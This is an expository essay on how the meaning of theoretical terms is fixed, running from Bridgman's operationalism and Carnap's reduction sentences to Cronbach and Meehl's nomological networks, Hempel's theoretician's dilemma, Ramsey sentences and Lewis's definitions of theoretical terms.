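# Defining theoretical constructs by a network of laws, and testing theories of hidden mental processes

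## Operational definition and why it proved too narrow

Many sciences use words for things that nobody observes directly, such as electrons in physics, or anxiety, intelligence and working memory in psychology. Philosophers of science have long asked how such words get their meaning. Since the mid-twentieth century, an influential answer has been that it comes from the laws and assertions in which the words occur. That answer grew out of the failure of a simpler one, that a scientific word means whatever scientists do to measure the thing it names.

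The word "anxious" shows the difficulty. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl imagined a test that seems to have something to do with anxiety. Its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam, .45 with their fraternity brothers' ratings of their "tenseness", and .68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means no such relation.) With correlations like these, some students with high scores will have dry palms, and some whose fraternity brothers rate them as tense will have low scores. None of these signs is obviously the one that should decide who is anxious.

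Anxiety is here a construct, an attribute or state that a theorist posits to explain observations. The sweat reading, the friends' ratings and the ticks on the questionnaire are observables, which an investigator can record without relying on the theory under test. One way out of the difficulty is to define anxiety by a single observable. An operational definition equates a concept with the procedure that measures it, so "anxious" might mean only "sweats at least this much on hearing of a failed exam". Psychology students still learn something like this. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) retells a classroom story in which a researcher who wants to study anger records loudness of voice or blood pressure and takes these as the operational definitions of anger.

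### Bridgman's two lengths

The idea came from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise one new gauge after another. Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects this problem with Bridgman's worry about concepts that nobody has a way to measure. The worry also came from Einstein's work on simultaneity. A physicist who can tell whether two events at the same place are simultaneous does not yet have a way to tell this for events far apart. Einstein supplied a separate test for distant events, which are simultaneous if light from both reaches the midpoint between them at the same time. Bridgman concluded that physicists had been calling distant events "simultaneous" without having given the word a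 meaning in such cases, and that they could have avoided a revolution by attending to what they actually did.

Bridgman's remedy, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), made him famous among philosophers: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Length was one of his examples. We can measure a house lot by laying a rod along it end over end and counting. We can't do that for the distance to the moon, but we can time a light signal's return and calculate the distance. These are different operations, so strictly speaking they define two concepts, and each should have its own name. A light signal would take too long to return from a remote star, so astronomers rely on longer chains of inference. Bridgman held that a distance of a hundred thousand light years is a different kind of thing from the hundred metres to a goal post.

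He did not expect physicists to give up the word "length". He conceded that they could keep one name where two procedures overlap and give the same numbers within experimental error, but he regarded this as only a practical justification for the shared name.

Psychologists took up the proposal more enthusiastically than physicists did. In two papers of 1935, Stanley Smith Stevens, early in his career at Harvard, asked psychologists to define all their concepts by public and repeatable operations. He argued that every operation rests on discrimination, the ability to tell one thing from another. His fellow student Douglas McGregor applied this idea to length, saying that an object is ten centimetres long when an observer can detect no difference between it and ten centimetres of the scale. On this view, a psychologist who studies loudness can measure which tones a listener can tell apart instead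 of asking about private sensations. Drawing on Harvard's archives, Verhaegh finds in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* that Stevens's teacher, Edwin Boring, supplied several of the boldest phrases. He also argues that the Harvard psychologists mostly used the doctrine to justify what they were already doing and to attack rival schools. The doctrine spread within a few years through most of American psychology. Edward Tolman, who ran rats through mazes at Berkeley, treated hunger as time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is also a feeling, but he needed something he could hold constant in an experiment.

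Bridgman disliked the result. At a symposium in 1953, he said he had "created a Frankenstein". The psychologists valued operations because they were public, whereas Bridgman thought a scientist can vouch only for operations he has performed himself.

### What the definition leaves out

Objections began almost at once. In 1928 L. J. Russell pointed out that, if each procedure defines its own concept, it means very little that a ruler and a surveyor's triangulation give the same length. As Green reports the argument, this agreement should impress us no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler on the same person's chest both reading 37. There is also no natural place to stop dividing procedures. Two rulers make two procedures, and so do two people using one ruler, or one person using it on two days. The philosopher Carl Hempel later complained that science would end up with endless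 concepts of length and temperature, when its aim was a simple and unified account of nature.

Bridgman had a reply to part of this. His critics assumed that the various procedures all measure one thing, length, but he thought scientists have to demonstrate this. That seems right as a rule of caution, but it fits badly with his account of meaning. Suppose the ruler and the light signal agree wherever both can be used. Either they measure one quantity, or they measure two unrelated quantities whose values happen to coincide. Someone who thinks a concept is nothing more than its procedure cannot state the difference between these possibilities, and so cannot investigate it.

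An operationally defined concept applies only where its procedure can be carried out. Nobody can apply "sweats on hearing of a failed exam" to a person who has never sat an exam, though such people are presumably anxious at times. Bridgman accepted this consequence for physics and warned against talk of lengths inside an electron. But scientists do use concepts beyond the range of their instruments, often with good reason. Chang describes the case of the potter Josiah Wedgwood, whose kilns were hot enough to vaporize the mercury and melt the glass of a thermometer. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks in great heat and used the shrinkage to build a new scale, starting from red heat. On Bridgman's strict view, this was a new concept and there was nothing more to ask. Yet everyone, including Wedgwood, wanted to know the Fahrenheit equivalents of the clay readings. He worked out a conversion using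 the expansion of silver and arrived at 21,877 degrees for his air furnace.

The chemist John Daniell did not believe such figures. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, so its melting point could not be four and a half times as high as a full red heat. Daniell relied on what people knew about fuel, draught and melting, not on a rival thermometer. His argument makes sense only if "temperature" already meant more than the reading of any one instrument.

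The most serious objection for psychology, where nearly every measure is open to doubt, is probably that a procedure cannot be a bad measure of a concept it defines. Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that, on the extreme view, every method of measurement is automatically valid by convention. An investigator who defines anxiety by sweat could never discover that a hot laboratory had spoiled the readings, since the students in the hot room would by definition be more anxious. Yet even Bridgman ranked some operations above others. Green observes that saying an electronic watch keeps better time than a spring-driven one makes sense only if time exists apart from what each watch shows.

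By 1938 Bridgman admitted that his equation of meaning with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". A more modest version of his demand still has defenders, including Chang, who values it as a way of keeping theories open to test. In Bridgman's own example, physicists of the 1920s gave the electron's diameter as 10⁻¹³ cm. They had not measured it but calculated it from the equations of electrodynamics, assuming that equations confirmed at larger scales also hold at very small ones. Testing that assumption requires measuring small lengths independently. If the only small lengths available come from the equations themselves, the test is circular, and a question that looked empirical no longer is. A scientist who keeps asking how to measure such a length independently will notice this problem.

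The philosopher Uljana Feest defends operational definitions on other grounds, as tools for exploring something that researchers do not yet understand. On her reading, psychologists who offered such definitions were stating, partially and provisionally, which observations they would count as signs of what they were studying. In *‘Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart’*, a conversation with Sutton (2025), she gives the example of implicit memory, which researchers first identified as the kind of memory that priming tests reveal. (In such a test, an earlier encounter with, say, a word affects how a person later responds to it, whether or not the person remembers the encounter.) The test let them study the phenomenon, and they could revise their idea of it later. This practice is sensible, but it departs from Bridgman's theory of meaning, because a definition that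 researchers expect to revise cannot be all that they mean by the word.

### Carnap's halfway step

The logical positivists, philosophers who wanted to tie all scientific language to experience, had reached a similar difficulty through logic. Rudolf Carnap, one of their leaders, held in 1928 that every scientific concept can be explicitly defined in terms of observational concepts. Lutz, in *Two Constants in Carnap’s View on Scientific Theories*, traces how Carnap gave this up in the next decade because he had come to think that words for dispositions cannot be defined this way. A disposition is a tendency to react in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a fragile thing's tendency to break when struck.

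The example that Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), works through is "soluble in water". The obvious definition is that a thing is soluble if and only if, whenever someone puts it in water, it dissolves:

Soluble(x) ≡ for every time t: [InWater(x, t) → Dissolves(x, t)]

Suppose a wooden match burnt up completely yesterday without ever touching water. In the logic Carnap used, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. For this match, "InWater" is false at every time, so the conditional on the right is true at every time, and the match counts as soluble even though wood does not dissolve. The same reasoning would make every untested thing soluble, including bricks.

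Carnap's solution was to move the test condition to the front:

For every x and t: InWater(x, t) → [Soluble(x) ≡ Dissolves(x, t)]

In words, if someone puts x in water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Carnap called this a reduction sentence. It determines whether anything that has been in water is soluble, but it leaves the question open for the match, which was never in water.

One could close the gap by counting all untested things as insoluble, or all of them as soluble. Carnap thought that scientists want neither, and that they prefer to leave such cases open until they know more. If they laid down a definition too early, they would have to revoke it. Reduction sentences let them add to a term's meaning as they learn more, without revoking what they had already laid down. Suppose chemists establish that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble.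 Other pieces of wood have been in water and have not dissolved, so the match was insoluble. If no sample of a substance has ever been in water, its solubility remains undecided until another law settles it.

Carnap's scheme also deals better with multiple procedures. One can measure an electric current by the heat in the wire, the deflection of a magnetic needle, or the silver it deposits from a solution. Strictly, Bridgman would have counted these as three concepts. Carnap writes a reduction sentence for each method, all for the same term. Together, these sentences imply that when the needle moves a certain distance, a certain amount of silver is deposited per minute. This implication doesn't mention current, and it is a claim about the world that could have been false. The agreement between methods, which Bridgman treated as a convenience for naming, becomes part of what scientists assert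 when they use the word "current".

Reduction sentences are still only a halfway step, because each one makes its test decisive whenever someone carries it out. A sugar lump will not dissolve in water already saturated with sugar, so the reduction sentence for "soluble", as it stands, classifies the lump as insoluble. If the same lump then dissolves in fresh water an hour later, the sentence classifies it as both soluble and insoluble, which is a contradiction. Chemists can fix this by describing the test more carefully. A psychologist using signs of anxiety that correlate at .50 cannot do the same, because nobody knows how to list the reasons why anxious people sometimes have dry palms.

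### Hunger and the hours since feeding

Carnap's scheme did not by itself settle whether psychologists who use a word like "hunger" are abbreviating facts about behaviour or claiming that something is going on inside the animal. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, complained that their colleagues switched between these two uses without noticing, and proposed a separate name for each.

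An intervening variable is a quantity that one computes from observables and nothing more. The electrical resistance of a wire is of this kind, since it amounts to the current that a given voltage produces. Their main example from psychology was "habit strength", in the learning theory of Clark Hull:

habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t its delay, t′ the gap in time between stimulus and response, and N the number of rewards so far; the other letters are constants. Hull named the whole product habit strength. He could as well have named only the last bracket, or multiplied out some of the others and named what remained, and MacCorquodale and Meehl counted fifteen equivalent ways of dividing the formula. The data don't favour any of them, so convenience is the only reason to prefer one such variable to another. If animals respond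 as the equation predicts, then habit strength "exists" in the trivial sense that the equation holds, and accepting the findings while rejecting the concept would be meaningless.

A theorist who uses a hypothetical construct also asserts that an entity or process exists which nobody has observed. Examples are the electron and the particles of a gas in the kinetic theory. If we assume that a gas consists of tiny bodies obeying the laws of mechanics, and add some simplifications, we can derive the law that pressure times volume is constant at a given temperature. The existence of the particles cannot be derived from the law, so the law could be correct even if the particles did not exist. MacCorquodale and Meehl, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, called what the theorist adds "surplus meaning".

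Because of the surplus, they held hypothetical constructs to a stricter standard, requiring them to be compatible with what neighbouring sciences have established. They thought psychoanalysts regularly broke this rule with "libido". Psychoanalysts start by using the word as a harmless general term for sexual needs, but soon describe libido as flowing, getting dammed up and running back into old channels, although the nervous system has nothing like the pipes this would require. This standard does not require psychologists to do physiology. Cronbach and Meehl later stressed that most constructs that tests are meant to measure are traits, such as latent hostility, and are unlikely to be physiological.

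Hunger can be of either kind. If the word only stands for the part that "hours since feeding" plays in an equation for a rat's behaviour, it is an intervening variable, and no discovery about the rat's insides could show that the psychologist was wrong to use it. But suppose two rats last ate ten hours ago, and one has been running in a wheel while the other slept. Measured by hours since feeding, they are equally hungry. A theorist who uses "hunger" to mean a need of the tissues will disagree because, as Cronbach and Meehl note, this measure ignores how much energy the animal has used. The same theorist can also criticize Tolman's other measure of the demand for food, which was how often a rat would cross an electrified grid to reach it, because a rat that tolerates shocks well will cross more often at the same level of need. Both criticisms are reasonable, but neither would be possible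 if hunger were just the number of hours or crossings. They depend on beliefs about how need rises with exertion, falls with eating and competes with pain. Cronbach and Meehl went on to look for the meaning of a construct in such a network of laws.

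## Defining a construct by the laws it appears in

Cronbach and Meehl drew on an analogy that Carl Hempel had published three years earlier in *Fundamentals of Concept Formation in Empirical Science* (1952). Hempel compared a scientific theory to a net hanging in the air. The knots are the theory's terms, and the threads between them are its laws and definitions. The ground below is what people can observe, and strings connect some of the knots to it. Each string is an interpretive sentence, which links a term to something observable, as when a physicist treats the height of a mercury column as a sign of temperature. To make a prediction, a scientist starts from an observation, follows a string up into the net, moves along the threads, and follows another string down to an observation that nobody has made yet.

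Not every knot needs a string. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, describes how a physicist would use Newton's mechanics to predict the path of a rocket coasting a hundred miles above the moon. Instrument readings, together with rules of measurement, let the physicist assign the moon and the rocket a mass, a position and a velocity each. The law of gravitation then gives the force between them:

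F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between their centres, and G is a constant. The physicist uses this force and Newton's laws of motion to calculate where both bodies will be at a later time, then applies the rules of measurement in reverse to convert these positions into the readings that instruments should show.

The physicist never reads the force off an instrument, so "force" has no direct link to observation here. But a wrong value for the force would lead to wrong predictions of later readings, so observations still count for or against what the physicist says about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), every method of determining a force relies on some law of mechanics. Even a spring balance, which seems to measure force directly, relies on Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion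 to the force on it.

Carnap's reduction sentences had given each term its own test. Hempel required only that the interpretive sentences and the laws together have observable consequences. Rozeboom, in *The Crisis in Philosophical Semantics*, argues that words must be able to acquire meaning in some such way. If a word's meaning is not inborn, and nobody can teach it by pointing at an example, he sees no source for it except the word's use alongside other words that already have meaning.

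### The six principles

Cronbach and Meehl turned this picture into six principles for psychologists. The first is that making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the interlocking system of such laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. The second principle is that the laws may connect observables with each other, constructs with observables, or constructs with other constructs, and may be strict or statistical.

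A small network for anxiety will show how these laws work together. Suppose an experimenter tells some students that they have failed a psychology exam, and a theorist wants to explain how they react. The theorist posits two constructs. One is proneness to anxiety. The other is free working memory, meaning how much a student can hold in mind and work with at that moment. There are four observables: the student's score on an anxiety questionnaire from the week before, the sweat on the student's palms after the news, the longest string of digits the student can then repeat backwards, and the student's mistakes in mental arithmetic. The theorist asserts five statistical laws:

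- Students who are more prone to anxiety score higher on the questionnaire.
- Students who are more prone to anxiety sweat more after the news.
- Students who are more prone to anxiety have less free working memory after the news.
- Students with less free working memory repeat shorter strings of digits.
- Students with less free working memory make more mistakes in arithmetic.

The law about anxiety and working memory connects two constructs, and each of the others connects a construct with an observable. Together, these laws imply others that connect observables with each other. If a student called Ruth scores high on the questionnaire, she is probably more prone to anxiety than most, since anxiety-prone students tend to score high. After the bad news, she will probably have less free working memory than most of her classmates, so she will probably repeat a shorter string of digits. If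 this reasoning is right, high scorers as a group will repeat shorter strings than low scorers. This prediction is only about observables, so anyone with the questionnaire and a list of digits can check it.

Each probabilistic law in a chain weakens the prediction. Suppose the questionnaire score correlates .8 with proneness to anxiety, proneness correlates −.5 with free working memory, and free working memory correlates .7 with the length of the string. If the relations are linear and the score is related to string length only through this chain, the expected correlation between the two is .8 × (−.5) × .7 = −.28. Without the second condition, the correlations along a chain may not even settle the sign of the correlation between its ends. If A correlates .5 with B, and B correlates .5 with C, the correlation between A and C can still be anything from −.5 to 1. To derive predictions from statistical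 laws, a theorist has to state which connections are absent as well as which are present. Cronbach and Meehl therefore asked for explicit and public steps of inference, though they allowed the steps to be probabilistic.

Their third principle is that a construct is admissible in science only if it occurs in a network in which at least some laws involve observables. The construct itself may be far from observation. Our theorist might add that anxious students worry, and that worry takes up working memory. "Worry" would have no observable attached to it directly, but it would be admissible because it is one of the links between the questionnaire and the digits. The theorist would have combined worry with other constructs to make predictions, without reducing it to any observation.

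The fourth principle is that researchers learn more about a construct by adding laws to its network or by making the existing laws more definite. A new construct has few connections and gains more as research proceeds. Cronbach and Meehl observed that in their day the electron had more accepted properties than the neutrino, which physicists had posited much later.

By their fifth principle, an addition to the network is justified if it leads to new laws that observation confirms, or if it reduces the number of laws needed to predict the same observations. Putting "worry" between anxiety and working memory does neither, since the theorist now needs two laws where one was enough. But suppose the theorist also claims that students stop worrying as soon as they learn that the exam won't count, while their palms go on sweating for several minutes. Then their recall of digit strings should recover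 before their palms dry. If this new prediction proved correct, adding worry would be justified. When observations do not fit the network, the same principle gives scientists some freedom to choose which part to change, so several different networks may be equally defensible for a time.

The last principle answers the question about Bridgman's two lengths. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct, even if nobody has compared them directly. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in the laboratory, although no single procedure works for both, because the laws of physics connect both procedures with one quantity. They can be more confident of this when more evidence supports that part of the network. Operational definitions left researchers no way to state the hypothesis that two procedures measure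 one thing, but in a network they can state it and then support it or give it up.

### Implicit definition and vagueness

The five laws in the anxiety network define "anxiety" implicitly. They fix the word's meaning by how it occurs in them, without supplying a phrase that could replace it. Similarly, a geometer can leave "point" and "line" undefined and lay down axioms, such as that exactly one line passes through any two points. The words then stand for whatever satisfies the axioms.

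Usually, more than one thing satisfies a given set of laws. Suppose a mathematician introduces a relation R with two axioms: nothing bears R to itself, and if a bears R to b and b bears R to c, then a bears R to c. "Older than" satisfies both axioms, and so does "heavier than". A third axiom might exclude one of these, but other relations would probably remain. Cronbach and Meehl noted that even formal systems usually allow several interpretations, and they thought psychology was nowhere near having a formal system. Its laws are crude and half explicit, and many are missing. They admitted that where the network is thin, the implicit definition is "disturbingly loose". They concluded that nobody can yet say exactly what anxiety is, and that psychologists will be able to do so only once they have found every law in which it occurs.

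A loose network can still be useful. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the Psychopathic Deviate scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Its makers developed the scale with hospital patients whom psychiatrists had diagnosed as asocial and amoral psychopaths. Later researchers found high scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, high school students who went on to drop out, and nurses whose supervisors judged them unafraid of mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl challenged their readers to write a short description of behaviour that fits both the hunters and the actors. "Breaks society's rules", for example, fits only the hunters. Yet they thought any clinician who knew the questionnaire could have guessed all these results, because clinicians have a rough theory of the personality behind the scores. They may have overstated this. Experts asked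 to predict the hunters' results named this scale, a different one, or both, so the rough theory allowed more than one prediction.

Cronbach and Meehl accepted that changing the network in effect redefines the construct. This creates a difficulty when theories change. The physicists Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr, for example, held different theories of the atom. If each man's theory determined what he meant by "electron", it is hard to say whether Bohr corrected Rutherford or was describing something else. Hempel wrote that working scientists instead treat observable criteria as symptoms of something that exists independently of those criteria, and treat laws added later as further claims about the same thing. His description seems truer to psychology as well. A psychologist who discovers that anxiety narrows people's attention will think she has learned something about the state she was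 already studying. The network account could allow for this if a few central laws fixed the meaning of "anxiety" and the rest were open to revision, but Cronbach and Meehl gave no rule for picking out the central ones.

They were clearer about what happens when two people hold different networks at the same time. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others, and a colleague also includes repressed hostility. A new test gives high scores to some mild-mannered patients who have never hit anyone but who, on other evidence, repress a lot of hostility. The colleague will take these scores as evidence that the test measures aggressiveness, and the first psychologist will take them as evidence that it doesn't. Both have read the data correctly, but they attach different laws to the word, so they expect different people to score high.

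For this reason Cronbach and Meehl held that public validation, the process of gathering evidence that a test measures a construct, is impossible unless its users accept substantially the same network. Someone who publishes a test must state the theory behind it clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. A user who rejects the theory cannot simply adopt the publisher's evidence, and has to validate the test again for the construct as he understands it. The users' networks don't have to match completely. Both psychologists expect people who often start fights to score high, so they can share evidence about that. They could also agree to use separate words for assault and the broader trait, and then ask which of the two the test measures.

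### The theoretician's dilemma

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner argued that psychologists do not need constructs to get from one observation to another. If an observable event lawfully determines a hidden state, and the hidden state lawfully determines a response, then the response depends lawfully on the event, and psychologists can more easily study that relation directly. On this argument, once we have derived the prediction that high scorers repeat shorter strings of digits, we could keep the prediction and drop anxiety and working memory.

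Hempel turned this argument into what he called the theoretician's dilemma. If the terms and principles of a theory don't serve their purpose, they are unnecessary. If they do, they establish definite connections among observable phenomena, but then a law that states those connections directly could replace them, so they are still unnecessary.

He illustrated the second half with floating. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" is a poor law about observables, because some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. Physicists improve on it by introducing specific gravity, which is weight divided by volume. A solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's. This law covers the exceptions and applies to all solids and liquids. But we can replace "specific gravity" in the law with "weight divided by volume" and drop the new term without any loss.

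Most theoretical terms, unlike specific gravity, have no explicit definition, but Hempel showed that the argument can be extended to them. Suppose a theory T, together with an observation O₁, implies a further observation O₂. Then T on its own implies the sentence "if O₁, then O₂", which contains no theoretical terms. If we collect all such sentences that T implies, we can deduce from them every observation that we could deduce with T. The logician William Craig had proved in 1953 that, under very mild conditions, such a collection can be written as an axiom system.

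Hempel granted all this but denied that scientists should give up theoretical terms. Craig's method always produces infinitely many axioms, which include every observational consequence of the theory in one wording or another. The method therefore simplifies nothing, and a scientist who had only these axioms would get no ideas from them about where to look next. A scientist who thinks of electric currents or subconscious mechanisms, by contrast, has a reason to look for new ways of detecting them.

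These are practical advantages, and a determined opponent could dismiss them as conveniences. Hempel's other argument is harder to dismiss. The dilemma assumes that a theory's only job is to support deductions, but scientists also use theories to draw conclusions that are merely probable. Let P mean "is white phosphorus", and consider a theory with seven laws:

P → smells of garlic
P → dissolves in turpentine
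P → dissolves in vegetable oils
P → dissolves in ether
P → burns the skin
P → I
I → F

Here I means "has an ignition temperature of 30°C", and F means "bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C". Nobody can use these laws to deduce one observation from another, because whatever we observe, all seven would be true if nothing in the world were white phosphorus and nothing had that ignition temperature. The theory therefore has no observational consequences apart from truths of logic, and Craig's method would replace it with a system with no empirical content.

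Yet a chemist can use the theory to make a prediction. Suppose a lump smells of garlic, dissolves in all three liquids and burns the skin. Each of these properties sometimes occurs without the others, so finding all five in one lump is good evidence, though not proof, that it is white phosphorus. If it is, the chemist can deduce that it will burst into flame in warm air. The step from the five properties to white phosphorus is inductive, and the chemist needs the theoretical term "white phosphorus" to get from those properties to the prediction.

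Once the chemist has seen many lumps burn, she can rely on the rule "a thing with all five properties will probably burst into flame in warm air", which contains no theoretical terms. But before anyone has warmed such a lump, her reason for believing the rule is what she believes about white phosphorus. Hempel's argument is therefore strongest when people must predict something they have not yet observed, as psychologists usually must. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that one could use their imaginary test to predict sweating without mentioning anxiety, because the correlation between test scores and sweating is known. A counsellor, however, usually has to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has worked out a correlation, and must rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general.

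### What Hempel gave up

From 1965 onwards, Hempel criticized the account of theories that his 1958 essay had relied on. *On Hempel on Hempel* (Lutz, 2024) traces this change through four lectures. On this standard view, as Hempel described it, a theory consists of a calculus, which is a set of formulas whose terms have no meaning yet, and a set of correspondence rules, which interpret those terms by connecting them with observation. In 1965 Hempel called this picture misleading, and by 1969 he doubted that it was adequate.

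One of his objections was that scientists state the basic principles of a new theory partly in words that everyone already understands, rather than starting from bare formulas. For example, they describe the molecules of a gas as moving and colliding. He also objected that what a theory explains is often far from plain observation. Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom explains the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits, and "wavelength" is a term from an earlier theory.

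His most important objection was to implicit definition. If the laws of a theory are true because they define its terms, they are true by convention, and no experiment could count against them. The same goes for correspondence rules. But several correspondence rules for one term can together imply a law that might be false, as Carnap's rules for measuring a current showed, so they cannot all be decisions about how to use a word. Hempel had recognized this as early as 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*.

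Hempel proposed replacing the calculus and its rules with internal principles, which describe the entities and processes that a theory posits, and bridge principles, which connect these with phenomena that scientists could describe before they had the theory. Both kinds make claims about the world. Lutz argues that this was hardly a change, and the 1958 essay supports him on several points. Hempel had already written there that the basic vocabulary had to be understood in advance but need not be observational, and he had treated the laws and the interpretive sentences as a single theory.

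The network picture survives this criticism with a small change. The network must connect its constructs to terms that people understand without the theory in question, but those terms need not be purely observational. Rozeboom likewise allowed for many layers of language, in which a term may be theoretical relative to the layers below it and observational relative to those above. For example, a psychologist may treat anxiety as a construct, while a physician with a theory of heart disease treats a patient's anxiety as data.

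Hempel's objection to truth by convention is more serious for Cronbach and Meehl, because they wanted the laws about anxiety to give the word its meaning and also wanted evidence to be able to overturn those laws. Lutz points out that Carnap had by then proposed a way to have both, by separating a theory's overall claim about the world from the stipulations about its terms. He used the Ramsey sentence, invented by Frank Ramsey in 1929, which replaces each theoretical term with "there is something that..."

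## Turning the network into an explicit definition

To apply Carnap's proposal to the anxiety network, we can join its five laws with "and" to state the whole theory in one long sentence. This sentence contains two new terms, "proneness to anxiety" and "free working memory". Logicians write a sentence like this as T[t], where t is the list of new terms and T[ ] is the rest of the sentence, including words such as "questionnaire", "sweat" and "digits".

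### Ramsey's sentence and Carnap's

To form the Ramsey sentence, we replace the new terms with variables and assert that something fits:

∃x T[x]

Here ∃x means "there is an x such that", and x can stand for a whole list of things. The anxiety network becomes "There are two attributes, x and y, such that students with more x score higher on the questionnaire, sweat more after the news and then have less y, and students with less y repeat shorter strings of digits and make more mistakes in arithmetic."

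The Ramsey sentence drops the words "anxiety" and "working memory" but keeps the theory's predictions. Suppose we can derive from T[t] that high scorers repeat shorter strings. The derivation assumes nothing about anxiety and working memory beyond the laws in T[t], so it works for any pair of attributes that fits those laws. According to the Ramsey sentence, such a pair exists, so the prediction follows from it too. Conversely, T[t] implies its Ramsey sentence, because if anxiety and working memory fit the laws, some pair does. The theory and its Ramsey sentence therefore have the same consequences in the old vocabulary.

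The Ramsey sentence can't tell us what "anxiety" means, since the word doesn't occur in it. For that, Carnap added a second sentence, now called the Carnap sentence:

∃x T[x] → T[t]

In words, if any pair of attributes fits the five laws, then proneness to anxiety and free working memory are such a pair.

In a 1959 lecture, published in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* (Psillos, 2000), Carnap explained why these two sentences solve the problem Hempel had raised. Together they are equivalent to the original theory, and the Ramsey sentence contains all of its factual content. To show that the Carnap sentence contains none, Carnap formed its own Ramsey sentence: "There is a v such that, if anything fits T, then v fits T." This is true whatever the world is like. If something fits T, we can let v be that thing. If nothing does, the "if" part is false, and the conditional is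 true of anything we choose, just as "if someone puts it in water, it dissolves" was true of the match that never touched water.

A psychologist can therefore accept the Carnap sentence as a convention and leave the Ramsey sentence open to refutation. If no two attributes behave as the five laws require, the Ramsey sentence is false, but the convention about the word "anxiety" is unaffected. Hempel called the idea "very ingenious", but he and the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that scientists can revise either part when the evidence goes against the theory. Psillos points out that Carnap never claimed that conventions are safe from revision. Carnap drew the distinction within one language, and scientists who replace a whole theory have to draw it again for the new theory.

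Carnap had reinvented Ramsey's method. He presented it as his own at a conference in 1955. He looked up Ramsey's essay only after reading *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, and found that he had already underlined the passage describing the method.

A Ramsey sentence keeps what we can deduce from a theory, but it may lose what the theory makes probable. Hempel's seven laws about white phosphorus show how. Their Ramsey sentence is "There are properties X and Y such that whatever has X smells of garlic, dissolves in the three liquids, burns the skin and has Y, and whatever has Y bursts into flame in warm air." This is a truth of logic, because we can choose properties that nothing has. A rival chemist might hold that white phosphorus does *not* burst into flame in warm air. The Ramsey sentence of the rival theory is a truth of logic for the same reason, so the two Ramsey sentences are logically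 equivalent. They therefore can't support the opposite predictions that the two chemists make about a lump that smells of garlic.

Raatikainen's *Ramsification and Inductive Inference* traces this argument from a suggestion of Hempel's through the later work of Israel Scheffler and Ilkka Niiniluoto. Scheffler's version inferred phosphorus from the smell and then the flame from phosphorus, using two rules of inductive inference that together would let any statement confirm any other. Niiniluoto avoided this problem by taking the smell and the theory together as evidence for the flame, in a single step. Other critics replied that a theory with no observable consequences cannot support any prediction, even before anyone turns it into a Ramsey sentence. But this assumes that only deductive consequences count, which Hempel had denied. The argument seems sound, and it means that the Ramsey sentence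 cannot always fully replace the theory.

It is also awkward to use. Carnap's example was a report of yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara. Without the word "temperature", we could say only that some quantity had a certain value there, and to make clear which quantity we meant we would have to repeat the whole of the theory. Carnap therefore looked for an explicit definition of each term. He used a symbol of the mathematician David Hilbert's, the epsilon operator: εx F(x) stands for some thing that is F, if there is one, without settling which. His definition was

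t = εx T[x]

which makes the new terms stand for some list of things that fits the theory. The definition is deliberately incomplete. If a = εn (n = 1 or n = 2 or n = 3), then a is one of these three numbers, but the question whether a is 1 has no answer, and no fact or calculation could supply one. Carnap thought this was just what physicists needed, since it let them make a term more specific later by adding postulates.

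### Lewis's definition

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis kept the method but made two changes. One concerned which terms count as old. Carnap's old terms were observational, such as "blue" and "warmer than". Lewis, like Hempel, counted as old any term that people understood before the theory was introduced, whatever it refers to. His old terms include mathematical vocabulary, words such as "because", and phrases such as "living creature too small to see".

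His other change was to require that exactly one thing fits. He defined the new terms by

t = the unique x such that T[x]

If the theory introduces several terms, each one names the corresponding member of the only list that fits.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explained the idea with a detective story. The guests at a country house gather in the drawing room, and the detective tells them how X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body. He says that seventeen years ago X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that last week Y and Z met in a bar in Reading, that on Tuesday at 11:17 p.m. Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard these names and the detective doesn't explain them, but they understand the story because they know every other word in it. The detective has described three roles and used the names for whoever filled them.

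Suppose the guests learn that the story is true with Plum as X, Peacock as Y and Mustard as Z. These three people, in that order, are a realization of the story. If no other three people make it true, the guests have to conclude that X is Plum. Because "X" meant whoever did what the story says X did, they don't need a further reason, such as a preference for simple theories.

If nobody fits the story, or comes close, the names refer to nobody. Likewise, "phlogiston", chemists' name for a substance they once thought burning things give off, refers to nothing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected to Carnap that the terms of a false theory would then be meaningless, when the theory is merely wrong. Lewis answered that such terms are like "the moon of Venus". Venus has no moon, but we understand the phrase because we know what would have to exist for it to name something.

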